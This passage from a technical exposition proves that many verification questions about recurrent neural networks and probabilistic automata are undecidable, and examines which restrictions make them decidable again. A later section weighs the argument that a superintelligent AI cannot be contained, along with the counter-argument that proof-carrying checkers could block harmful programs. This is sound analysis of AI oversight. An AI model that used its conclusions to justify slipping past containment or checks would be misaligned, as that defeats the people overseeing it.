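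Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, linked this problem to the verification of feed-forward networks, which have a fixed number of layers and no loops. The task is to decide whether some real-valued input and its output together have a given property. For ReLU networks, this is NP-complete and therefore decidable. Isac and colleagues proved that for networks that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a function called NLReLU, the task is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

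In one direction of the proof, we translate the network into equations with exponentials. Since y = σ(x) exactly when (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, each sigmoid unit becomes one such equation, and similar equations describe the other units. An algorithm that decides Tarski's statements could then answer the verification question.

The other direction requires expressing multiplication and exponentials with activation functions. NLReLU computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and logarithms turn products into sums. For example, ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 6 expresses 2 · 3 = 6. Tarski's statements can alternate between "for all" and "there is", but a verification question can only be about whether a suitable input exists. Isac and colleagues handle this with an earlier theorem that every formula with exponentials has an equivalent that only uses "there is".

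The equivalence holds for networks that can combine all four functions. If Tarski's problem has a positive answer, verification is also decidable for feed-forward networks that use only sigmoids. But a negative answer would not show that verification is undecidable for them, since the networks in the theorem can also use other units.

Tarski's problem still appears to be open. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity*, a physics text from September 2026, lists a positive answer as a conjecture. A positive answer would let us check any given string on a sigmoid network with rational weights, so non-emptiness would be semi-decidable under all three tests. It would not let us check infinitely many strings at once.

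Feed-forward networks also become easier to verify if we accept approximate answers. Isac and colleagues cite a result that estimating the highest output to within a chosen error is NP-complete, and therefore decidable, for both sigmoid and ReLU networks when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Allowing such an error does not help for recurrent networks with sigmoid units, because Kilian and Siegelmann's signal has a wide gap.

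## Which verification questions become undecidable as a result?

Developers rarely need to know whether a network accepts any string at all, which is called the emptiness problem. They are more likely to ask whether it can ever output a certain label, whether it follows a given rule, whether a compressed copy gives the same verdicts as the original, or whether changing one letter can flip a verdict. All of these questions are undecidable if they cover strings of any length, because an algorithm for any one of them would also decide emptiness.

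### Reductions from emptiness

Suppose a network has one output unit per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Emptiness reduces to the question of whether such a network ever outputs class 1. Take any string classifier and let z = c·h + d be the number its output unit computes before applying the sigmoid. The new network gives class 1 the score z, class 2 the score 0 and every other class the score −1, with ties going to class 2. It outputs class 1 exactly when z > 0, so it never outputs class 1 if and only if the classifier accepts no string under the test >.

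With only two labels, asking whether a network never outputs "accepted" is the emptiness problem, and asking whether it never outputs "rejected" is asking whether it accepts every string. Changing the signs of the output weights and the output bias replaces the output y with 1 − y, which turns one question into the other. The new network accepts every string when acceptance is tested with ≥ if and only if the old one accepts no string when it is tested with >.

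A regular specification is a rule that an ordinary finite automaton can check, such as "every flagged text contains a link". A network conforms to the rule if every string it accepts obeys the rule. If no string obeys the rule, a network conforms only when it accepts nothing, so no algorithm can decide conformity for all networks and all rules. The problem remains undecidable for more sensible rules, such as the one about links. Suppose we add a letter c, which stands for a link, to any probabilistic automaton with a threshold above 0. Whenever the automaton reads c, it moves to a non-final state that it never leaves. Strings that contain c then have acceptance probability 0, and all other strings keep their old probabilities. The rule "every accepted string contains c" therefore holds if and only if the original automaton accepts nothing.

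We can reduce emptiness to equality by comparing the given network with one whose output weights are all 0 and whose output bias is −1. This second network outputs σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 for every string, so it accepts nothing under any of the three tests. The two networks therefore have the same language if and only if the given network's language is empty.

A classifier is robust if changing one letter of a string never changes its output, however long the string is. To prove that robustness is undecidable, we take a probabilistic automaton, again with a threshold above 0, and add three states and two letters, G for "go" and S for "stop".

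| Current state | On G | On S | On an old letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New start state | waiting state | dead state | dead state |
| Waiting state | dead state | dead state | moves as the old automaton does on its first letter |
| Any old state | dead state | dead state | moves as before |
| Dead state | stays | stays | stays |

For any non-empty string w of old letters, the new automaton accepts Gw with the same probability that the old automaton accepts w. It accepts all other strings with probability 0. If the old automaton accepts some w, the new one accepts Gw and rejects Sw, so changing one letter changes the verdict. If the old automaton accepts nothing, the new one rejects everything, so no change to a string can change the verdict. The new automaton is therefore robust if and only if the old one's language is empty.

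The waiting state is not final, even if the old start state is. Without the waiting state, the string G would get the old automaton's probability for the empty string. For the automata built from Post's problem, that probability always passes the test, so G would be accepted whether or not the problem has a solution.

Bollig's construction turns the new automaton into a network. With five word pairs and the test =, the old automaton has four states and five letters, so the new one has seven states and seven letters, and the network has 49 hidden units. If we start from Condon and Lipton's automata instead and enlarge the output weights as before, no algorithm can decide which of two cases holds: either changing one letter can take the output from below 0.0001 to above 0.9999, or the output is below 0.0001 for every string.

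### Questions that stay decidable

We can decide how a ReLU network labels one given string by running it with exact arithmetic. We can also decide whether substituting letters in that string changes the label, because there are only finitely many variants to try.

The number of variants can still be enormous. An email of 1,500 characters over Chiper and Ionescu's alphabet of 95 symbols has 1,500 · 94 = 141,000 variants that differ in one character. If up to a tenth of the characters may change, as in their attacks, there are about 10⁵⁰⁶ variants. That is far too many to try, but a cleverer method might still answer the question for a particular network, and the undecidability theorem does not rule out such a method.

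Substitutions keep the length of the text fixed. If an attacker can instead add any amount of text at the end, there are infinitely many variants and the question becomes undecidable, even for a one-letter string. The automaton in the table rejects the string G, and it accepts some continuation of G if and only if the old automaton accepts some string.

A question about infinitely many strings can also be decidable, such as whether two probabilistic automata accept every string with the same probability. Suppose the automata have k₁ and k₂ states and final-state vectors f₁ and f₂. We put their state probabilities into one column vector v with k₁ + k₂ entries. Reading a letter multiplies v by that letter's fixed matrix, and the row vector (f₁, −f₂) times v is the difference between the two acceptance probabilities.

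The algorithm builds a collection of vectors, starting with the start vector. It applies every letter's matrix to every vector in the collection and adds each result that is not a weighted sum of vectors already there. It can add only finitely many, since the collection holds at most k₁ + k₂ vectors, so it must finish. Every vector that the automata can reach is then a weighted sum of vectors in the collection. The acceptance probabilities are therefore equal on all strings if and only if the difference is 0 for each vector in the collection. *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata* (2014) states this criterion geometrically, requiring all reachable vectors to be orthogonal to the final vector. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) gives an efficient randomised algorithm that also outputs a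 string on which the automata differ, if there is one.

If two automata differ, they differ on some string with fewer than k₁ + k₂ letters. No bound of this kind can exist for the shortest accepted string. Post's problem is to decide whether the automata for the two sides of the word pairs have equal probabilities on *some* non-empty string, which no algorithm can do. But it is easy to decide whether they have equal probabilities on *every* string. For the pairs (10, 101) and (11, 1), they do not, because the probabilities on the single letter α are 1/4 and 5/8.

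The algorithm does not determine whether two automata accept the same strings, because they can do so even when their probabilities differ. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of automata with given thresholds, because when one automaton accepts nothing, the question becomes whether the other also accepts nothing, which is undecidable.

For ReLU networks in general, even whether two networks always give exactly the same outputs is undecidable. The one-letter network that simulates a Turing machine outputs σ(−1/2) until its halting unit becomes 1, so it matches a network that always outputs σ(−1/2) if and only if the machine never halts. The algorithm for automata fails here because it relies on each letter acting on the vectors as a fixed matrix, which is no longer true when ReLU units replace negative values with zero.

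### Failures can be found, but not ruled out

One finite example is enough to refute any of the undecidable guarantees above. It could be a string with the forbidden label, an accepted string that breaks the rule, a string on which two networks disagree, or two strings that differ in one letter and get different verdicts. A search will therefore eventually find a failure if there is one, just as it would find an accepted string, but no procedure can confirm every correct guarantee.

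No algorithm can compute a length at which the search could safely stop, so the search may take extremely long. The busy beaver problem illustrates how long. The problem is to find extreme cases, such as the longest-running machines, among Turing machines with a given number of states that halt when started on a blank tape. The longest running time grows faster than any computable function of the number of states.

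*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) cites a five-state machine, found in 1989, that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a six-state machine, found in 2010, that takes more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. A network with a one-letter alphabet that simulates the five-state machine at four letters per step would accept no string shorter than about 189 million letters. The network for the six-state machine would be only slightly larger, but its shortest accepted string would have far more letters than there are atoms in the observable universe.

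For some questions, a search cannot even find every failure. The value 1 problem is to decide whether a probabilistic automaton's acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1. Finding a string accepted with probability 0.99 does not prove that they do, because there might be no string accepted with probability 0.999, and the same doubt remains at every higher probability below 1. According to *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (2014), the problem belongs to a higher level of undecidability than the halting problem, and no procedure can confirm every "yes" answer or every "no" answer.

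### Networks that generate text

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, proved similar results for networks that predict text. These networks also have one layer of ReLU units and rational weights, but they output a score for each possible next letter and one for stopping, instead of a single accepting output. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its letters, in order, and of stopping at the end.

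Such a network is consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. Otherwise, text generated by the network has some chance of never ending. To show that consistency is undecidable, Chen and colleagues added counters to a one-letter network that simulates a Turing machine. While the machine runs, the score for another letter rises by 1 at each step and the score for stopping falls by 1. Stopping becomes unlikely so quickly that, if the machine never halts, the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than 15%. If the machine halts, a unit switches on that makes the score for stopping rise twice as fast as the other score. The score for stopping eventually overtakes the other, so the text is certain to end. The network is therefore consistent if and only if the machine halts.

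The same network shows that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network gives any string a probability above a given number. If the machine never halts, no string has a probability above 0.12. If it halts, a string about three times as long as the machine's run has a probability of at least 0.25. The question matters for machine translation, where the most probable string is supposed to be the best translation.

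If we know that a network is consistent, we can decide whether any string has a probability above c. We list the strings and add up their probabilities until we find such a string or the total exceeds 1 − c. In the second case, the remaining strings have a combined probability below c, so none of them can have a probability above c. The search always ends because the total approaches 1. But even for consistent networks, no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its most probable string.

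The algorithm also relies on the network being consistent, which we can't test for in general and training does not guarantee. Chen and colleagues describe an inconsistent two-layer network whose training data consist of the single string "a". Training leaves this network unchanged because all the derivatives it uses are 0.

Equivalence and minimisation are undecidable too. Chen and colleagues use a network over a one-letter alphabet in which continuing and stopping are equally likely as long as the simulated machine runs. If the machine halts, the probability of stopping rises to about 0.73 for one step. The network is equivalent to one that always gives both options a probability of 1/2 if and only if the machine never halts. That network needs no hidden units, so no algorithm can decide whether a given network has an equivalent with at most a given number of hidden units.

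Chen and colleagues remark that equivalence is undecidable even for non-deterministic weighted automata, which generalise probabilistic automata by allowing numbers other than probabilities as weights. This is wrong for the automata considered here, which have ordinary numerical weights, because the algorithm with the collection of vectors also works for them. The 1968 result they cite concerns machines that translate strings into other strings.

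### Explaining a network with an automaton

Extracting a small automaton that behaves like a trained network can make the network easier to understand. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) asked whether we can check how well such an automaton matches the network. They considered the same kind of text-predicting network as Chen and colleagues, except that its softmax uses powers of 2 instead of powers of e.

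No algorithm can decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton assign the same probability to every string, even if the automaton is deterministic. The proof uses an automaton with only one state, which continues or stops with probability 1/2 each. The network does the same unless the Turing machine it simulates halts.

No algorithm can compute a distance between networks and automata either, whichever distance we choose. Two models have distance 0 exactly when they are equal, so computing the distance would decide equality. Marzouk and de la Higuera also asked whether a finite automaton accepts any string to which a network gives a probability above a chosen number. This is undecidable because the automaton could accept every string, and the question would then be whether the network gives any string a probability above that number.

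If an automaton and a network are both consistent, an algorithm can decide whether their probabilities differ by more than c on some string. It checks strings one by one until it finds such a difference or until the checked strings account for at least 1 − c of each model's probability. Each remaining string then has probability at most c under both models, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than c. Someone who extracts an automaton from a network known to be consistent can therefore check that it matches the network to within a chosen margin.

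### Undecidable or only expensive

Many of these questions become decidable if we limit the length of the strings or the number of steps, but they can still be very hard. A problem is NP-complete if we can check a proposed solution quickly and an efficient method for finding solutions would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have no known one. EXP-hard and NEXP-complete problems are harder, and we know that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows at most like a fixed power of the input's length.

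| Question | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does any string have a probability above c? | undecidable | NP-complete for consistent networks and strings of polynomial length |
| Does a network agree with an automaton on all strings? | undecidable | EXP-hard if the maximum length is written in binary |
| Can a repeatedly applied ReLU network reach a target region? | undecidable | NP-complete if the number of steps is written in unary, NEXP-complete if in binary |

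The first result is from Chen and colleagues and the second from Marzouk and de la Higuera. The third is from Bournez and colleagues, whose networks have layers of only four units and can start at any point in a given region.

How the limit is written matters because running time is measured against the length of the input. In unary, a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks, so an algorithm that simulates 1,000 steps takes time proportional to the input's length. In binary, the same limit takes ten digits, and each further digit doubles the number of steps. The question is the same in both versions, but a short input can require a very long simulation only when the limit is in binary.

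A decidable problem differs from an undecidable one in two ways, even if solving it could take longer than the age of the universe. First, these results describe the worst case, so an algorithm that is correct on every input may still be fast on the networks that people train. For an undecidable problem, every algorithm must give a wrong answer or no answer on some networks. Second, the limit on length means that a computable number of tests is enough for a guarantee, so faster computers and better methods can make more guarantees feasible.

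### Is almost every question undecidable?

Bollig infers from the undecidability of emptiness that the "majority of non-trivial verification tasks" are also undecidable. This resembles a theorem about Turing machines that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. A property of a machine is extensional if it depends only on the function the machine computes. Rice showed that every extensional property is undecidable unless all machines have it or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties that aren't extensional, such as whether a machine has five states, which is easy to decide.

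In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) proved a version of Rice's theorem for what they call RNN machines. An RNN machine has an unlimited number of registers and a program with conditional jumps. Besides the usual instructions for changing numbers, the program can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU. The program determines when the machine stops, and the machine may run forever. RNN machines can compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, and programs for either kind can be translated into programs for the other, so Rice's theorem also applies to RNN machines.

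Rice's theorem does not carry over to string classifiers, which always stop after the last letter. For example, accepting the string UUD is a property that depends only on a classifier's language, and some classifiers have it while others don't. Yet we can decide it by running the classifier on UUD. The same property is undecidable for Turing machines because a machine might never halt on UUD. Any other property that concerns only a fixed, finite set of strings is also decidable for ReLU classifiers.

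"Majority" is hard to interpret when there are infinitely many decidable questions and infinitely many undecidable ones. The claim is true in one sense, but uninformative. Every set of languages counts as an extensional property, and there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many algorithms, so almost all extensional properties are undecidable. But almost none of these properties can be described in words either, so nobody will ever want to verify them.

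Many natural guarantees about strings of any length are undecidable. In the reductions from emptiness above, the guarantee holds if the network accepts nothing and fails if it accepts even one string, though some reductions first make a small change to the network. Proving that another verification question is undecidable still requires its own reduction.

Whether robustness is decidable depends on how robustness and the network are defined. Dantsin and Wolpert give robustness as an example of an extensional property and define it as continuity, meaning that for each input, sufficiently small changes have only small effects on the output. An RNN machine can violate this because its program can jump to different instructions for nearly equal inputs. But if an ordinary ReLU network reads a fixed number of vectors, its output before any threshold is always continuous, so the answer to whether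 it is robust in this sense is always yes.

One of Dantsin and Wolpert's own examples has a similar problem. To measure the effect of insertions and deletions, they define the distance between two sequences as 1 − c/m, where c is the length of their longest common subsequence and m is the length of the longer sequence. Any sequence that differs from a given one of length n is then at least 1/(n + 1) away from it. If only changes smaller than that count as "sufficiently small", there are none, so every machine is robust. Their theorem does not apply to a property that all machines share. They also mention stricter definitions, such as uniform continuity, which requires the same standard of "small" for all inputs and does not have this problem.

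### Does this make AI systems unverifiable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a much broader conclusion from undecidability. It argues that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. It defines containment as stopping a program whenever running it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise. This would require an algorithm that decides whether a given program with a given input causes harm.

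"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" proves by a reduction from the halting problem that no algorithm can decide whether any given program will cause harm. For any program and input, we can write a new program that runs the first one on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if the first one halts. To apply this to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that it can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

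The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied a month later with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to verify particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system is correctly implemented, although no algorithm could do this for every program.

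Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that some programs predictably halt and that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs. But they think such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, because it would need a general programming language and information about the whole world to solve problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that a system can be highly capable without running arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

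Restricting verification to a single program does not by itself make it decidable, because one program can run any program it receives as input. The one-letter network with 2,084 hidden units has fixed weights, yet no algorithm can decide for every starting state whether it accepts a string. If a superintelligence worked like this and one of its actions were harmful, no algorithm could sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones.

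However, a system that can run any program can still be possible to verify. If we set the output weights of the same network to 0 and its output bias to −1, its hidden layer can still run any program, but the network accepts nothing, whatever the starting state. The proof takes one line because it doesn't depend on what the hidden layer does. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same idea when they assume that a program running in isolation can't hurt anyone. Real systems have to do something useful, and undecidability doesn't settle whether designers can limit such a system's actions in a way that makes a proof possible.

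Containment also doesn't require a correct answer for every program. A checker could approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety and block the rest. If the proofs used a correct definition of harm and a correct model of the world, the checker would never approve a harmful program, but it would block some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate. This is true if blocking a harmless program counts as an error, but the theorem doesn't imply that the checker must let any harmful program through.

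Suppose a set of axioms never leads to false conclusions and a computer can check proofs from it. Then some networks accept no string, but we can't prove this from the axioms. If every network with an empty language had such a proof, we could confirm emptiness by searching through all possible proofs. Emptiness would then be semi-decidable, which it isn't. Stronger axioms may let us prove emptiness for some of these networks, but others will always remain.

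CSER claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The evidence from small Turing machines is mixed. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines were believed, but not proven, to run forever. These machines came from a systematic search, so nobody had designed them to be difficult. In 2024, the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, completed a computer-checked proof that covers all five-state machines. This took decades, but it succeeded without a general algorithm for the halting problem, as CSER's argument suggests.

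In their 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubted that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, especially one that adapts by learning. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may be hard to predict in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. That risk does not depend on undecidability. Even when a guarantee about a system can be proved, people may start using the system before anyone proves it.

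## Which restrictions make the question decidable again, and at what cost?

The undecidability proofs need strings of any length and hidden values with any number of digits. If we limit either one, an algorithm can decide whether a network accepts any string, though it may take far too long to be useful. We can also require the influence of earlier input on the network to fade gradually, but this helps only if the network's outputs stay at least a known distance from the threshold.

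### Limiting the length

A finite alphabet has only finitely many strings of up to L letters, so we can run the network on all of them. With a two-letter alphabet and L = 100, there are about 2.5 · 10³⁰ such strings. This method fails if the inputs are real numbers, such as sensor readings, because there are infinitely many sequences even of length one.

For real inputs, we can unroll the network. A network that reads L items applies its hidden layer L times, so it computes the same function as a feed-forward network with L copies of that layer. For each hidden unit at each step, we introduce a variable z for the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias, and a variable h for its value. The ReLU then becomes the condition

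(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z).

As Bollig explains, such conditions belong to linear real arithmetic. Its statements combine addition, multiplication by fixed rational numbers, comparisons, logical connectives, and "for all" and "there is". An algorithm can decide whether a given statement of this kind is true. Bollig proves this by writing each real number as an infinite binary expansion and building a finite automaton that reads the expansions of all the variables in parallel. The automaton can check an addition digit by digit, storing the carry in its state. Standard operations on automata handle the connectives and "there is", and an algorithm can easily decide whether the final automaton accepts anything.

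Most verification questions only ask whether some input leads to a bad output. For feed-forward ReLU networks, this reachability problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is in NP by using a list of the active ReLU units as the solution to be checked. A unit is active if it passes on its input instead of returning 0. Once we fix this list, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input or show that there is none in polynomial time. The bad input itself could also serve as the solution to be checked, but only with a proof that its numbers don't need too many digits. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), gives this proof and extends the result to all piecewise linear activation functions.

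The hardness proof encodes logical formulas such as "(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃)". If the inputs are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) is 1 when the first clause is true and 0 when it is false. For a negated variable, we use 1 − x in place of x. Real inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network must penalise these. Bollig's version does this with extra outputs, but a recurrent classifier has only one. We can adapt the proof by adding the following term to the score for each variable:

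ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) − 1/2 − 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x).

This term is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and negative for every other x. The total score of a formula with k clauses therefore reaches k only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. With k as the threshold, a recurrent network that reads a single vector accepts some vector if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so the problem is NP-hard even for sequences of length one.

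The unrolled network grows with every step. A ReLU network with 64 hidden units, as many as Chiper and Ionescu's phishing filter, would have 96,000 after 1,500 letters, and so up to 2⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. *Reachability Is NP-Complete* shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, but a long enough input takes the unrolled network past any such limit. With sigmoid units, even the unrolled problem raises Tarski's exponential function problem again.

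A limit on length loses no generality if the system cuts off its input at that length, as the phishing filter does. Otherwise, the guarantee does not cover a string even one letter over the limit.

### Units that are only on or off

For strings of unlimited length, we can restrict the hidden units instead. Suppose each unit outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with n such units has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, plus the starting state if its values are not all 0 or 1, so it is a finite automaton.

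This gives a computable limit on the length of the shortest accepted string, a limit that ReLU networks lack. If a network passes through the same hidden state twice while reading an accepted string, we can remove the letters in between, and the network still accepts what is left. The shortest accepted string therefore has at most 2ⁿ letters.

The shortest accepted string can still be very long. For example, a network can have nine rings of hidden units, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 units, 100 in total. In each ring, one marked unit starts at 1 and the others at 0. With every letter, each unit copies the value of the unit before it, so the 1 moves one place round the ring. The output unit adds the values of the nine marked units, subtracts 9 and applies the sigmoid, so the output reaches 1/2 only when all nine marked units are 1 again. Under the test ≥ 1/2, the network first accepts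 after 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 · 19 · 23 = 223,092,870 letters.

Restricting a network to on-off units makes the question decidable, but the network can then recognise only the languages that a finite automaton can. This rules out, for example, the language of strings with equally many U's and D's. Such networks are also hard to train by the usual methods, because the slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere and so can't be used to adjust the weights.

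### Rounding every number

Finite precision also makes the question decidable for ReLU networks, because a network with n hidden units that stores each value in b bits has at most 2^(bn) hidden states. For 100 units and 32 bits, this is 2³²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁶³.

We can search through these states without storing them all. Walter Savitch's 1970 method decides whether the network can get from one state to another within a given number of steps. It tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half in the same way, reusing the first half's memory for the second. For 2³²⁰⁰ states, the search goes about 3,200 levels deep and stores a few states of 3,200 bits at each level, so a few megabytes are enough. In general, the memory grows only polynomially with the size of the network, but the search takes even longer than one that stores every state it has visited.

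There is probably no fast method for all such networks. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether several finite automata all accept some common string is PSPACE-complete. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all those in NP. A recurrent network can run all the automata at once, using Minsky's construction for each. Its output unit counts the automata that are in a final state and accepts if all of them are. The hidden values are always 0 or 1, so the problem stays PSPACE-hard even if the network stores each value in very few bits.

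### The objection that real computers are finite

The undecidability theorem does not apply to a network whose values are rounded to fit in a computer's finite memory. It is still relevant in practice, just as the halting problem is relevant to programs on real computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has finitely many memory states, so in principle an algorithm can decide whether a program confined to that memory ever stops. But there are about 2^(137 billion) of these states, far too many to search when debugging software.

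The objection is stronger for very small networks. A network with eight hidden units of four bits each has 2³² states, about 4.3 billion. A search needs one bit per state to record which states it has visited, or half a gigabyte in total. An ordinary computer can therefore decide whether such a network accepts at least one string, however long. For larger networks, a search would still end because the number of states is finite, but it might not end in a practical amount of time.

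A proof about the rounded network also may not hold for the exact one. Rounding makes the halving network accept a string that its exact version rejects, and it can make some of Condon and Lipton's networks reject strings that their exact versions accept.

Even two rounded versions of the same network can accept different strings. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds back to 1. If a unit adds 2⁻²⁴ to 1 twice, the result is still 1, but if it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 1 + 2⁻²³. If the threshold for acceptance lies between these results, the order of the additions determines whether the network accepts the string. A proof about the network on one device may therefore not hold on another that adds the same numbers in a different order.

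### Networks that forget

If letters read long ago have little effect on a network's output, short strings might be enough to test it. Suppose the absolute values of the weights from the old hidden state to each unit add up to at most 1/2. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so whenever the network reads the same letter in two different hidden states, the largest difference between corresponding hidden values shrinks by at least half.

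Suppose such a network has one hidden unit whose value h always lies between 0 and 1, and it accepts a string if the final h reaches the threshold. If two strings end in the same six letters, their final values differ by at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose also that no string gives a value within 0.01 of the threshold. If the network accepts one string and rejects another, their final values are then at least 0.02 apart, so the strings can't share their last six letters. The last six letters therefore determine whether the network accepts a string, and with a two-letter alphabet we only have to test the 126 strings of one to six letters.

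The halving network and the binary-fraction automaton both forget at this rate, but neither has such a margin for any threshold between 0 and 1, because their values come arbitrarily close to every number in that interval. Rabin described a variant whose values leave gaps. As a network, it replaces h by h/3 + 2/3 when it reads U and by h/3 when it reads D. If h starts at 0, its base-3 digits are always 0 or 2. With the threshold 76/81, or 0.2211 in base 3, no value comes closer to the threshold than 1/81, and the network accepts exactly the strings that end in UUU.

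Moving the threshold closer to 1 can make the same network accept only strings that end in n U's. An ordinary automaton needs n + 1 states for this, whereas Rabin's probabilistic automaton always has two. However, the margin shrinks to 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, so recognising longer endings requires greater precision.

Rabin proved that if all transition probabilities of an automaton are positive and every acceptance probability keeps a fixed margin from the threshold, then whether the automaton accepts a string depends only on a bounded number of its last letters. Suppose the smallest transition probability is Δ, the automaton has one final state, and every acceptance probability is more than δ away from the threshold. Then the last k letters are enough for any k with (1 − 2Δ)^(k−1) < 2δ. For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the last 19 letters are enough.

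The combination also makes rounding harmless if the margin is large enough. In the one-unit network that halves differences, suppose each step adds a rounding error of at most ε. Each later step shrinks that error by at least half, so the total error stays below ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε. If 2ε is less than the margin, the rounded network accepts the same strings as the exact one. Rabin proved similarly that if an automaton has a margin and all its transition probabilities are positive, sufficiently small changes to those probabilities do not change its language. This can fail when some probabilities are 0, even if the changes leave them at 0, as a counterexample by Harry Kesten shows.

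### A margin without forgetting, and forgetting without a margin

For probabilistic automata, a known margin around the acceptance threshold makes the question decidable, even if the effect of early inputs never fades. Rabin showed that if the threshold is isolated, meaning that every string's acceptance probability differs from it by at least some δ > 0, an ordinary finite automaton can recognise the accepted strings. If the probabilistic automaton has k states, one of them final, the ordinary automaton needs at most (1 + 1/δ)^(k−1) states.

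The proof compares the state probabilities that two strings produce. If these are close enough, they stay close when the automaton reads the same letters after both strings, because multiplying by transition probabilities never increases the total difference. The margin then ensures that both strings get the same verdict. An ordinary automaton therefore only has to distinguish strings whose state probabilities are far enough apart, and any set of strings that are all this far from one another is finite.

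This bound limits the search for an accepted string. For seven states and a margin of 0.01, the bound is 101⁶, so if the automaton accepts any non-empty string, it accepts one of at most about 10¹² letters.

A margin does not make the question decidable for ReLU networks in general. The output of the one-letter network that simulates a Turing machine always stays well away from 1/2, yet no algorithm can decide whether the network ever accepts. Rabin's argument fails for this network because differences between hidden values can grow. For example, when the network removes the top symbol from a stack, it multiplies the stack's value by 4, which makes differences lower down in the stack four times as large.

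Reducing the influence of earlier letters does not make the question decidable either, even for automata. In Rote's fixed seven-state automaton, all the transition probabilities are positive and nearly equal, so every letter removes most of the influence of the earlier ones. It is still undecidable whether the automaton accepts any string, because the acceptance probabilities can be so close to the threshold that even a tiny remaining influence can change whether a string is accepted.

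### Finding out whether there is a margin

To use Rabin's bound, we have to know the margin, but no algorithm can decide for every automaton and threshold whether there is one. This is called the isolation problem. *Pushing undecidability of the isolation problem for probabilistic automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) credits the undecidability theorem to Bertoni's work from the 1970s. *Two Undecidability Results in Probabilistic Automata Theory* (Kilian, 1985) also proves it.

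The automaton that compares the two texts in Post's problem helps explain why. Its acceptance probability is close to 1/2 if the texts agree over a long stretch. We can choose word pairs that imitate a Turing machine's run, leaving out the pairs that would complete a solution. We reverse the words because the automaton puts the latest letters first. If the machine runs forever, the texts can agree for as long as we like, so the probability comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. If the machine halts, the agreement has a maximum length, which leaves a gap around 1/2.

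Fijalkow and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable even for automata that make a random choice in only one state and on only one letter, and are otherwise deterministic. Their automaton simulates a more complicated one by returning to its single random choice for each coin toss. Extra letters in the input determine which transition it simulates next.

Restricting the inputs can make isolation decidable, meaning an algorithm can determine whether there is a margin around the cutpoint. *Decidability of cutpoint isolation for probabilistic finite automata on letter-bounded inputs* (2020) proves this for certain sets of strings in which the letters appear in a fixed order, such as any number of a's followed by any number of b's. Emptiness, the question of whether the automaton accepts any string at all, remains undecidable under this kind of restriction.

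Suppose instead that we know a margin exists but not how large it is. Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan wrote in 2017 that nobody knew whether emptiness was decidable in this case (*Emptiness Under Isolation and the Value Problem for Hierarchical Probabilistic Automata*). Rabin's theorem guarantees that an equivalent ordinary automaton exists, but without the size of the margin we don't know how many states it needs.

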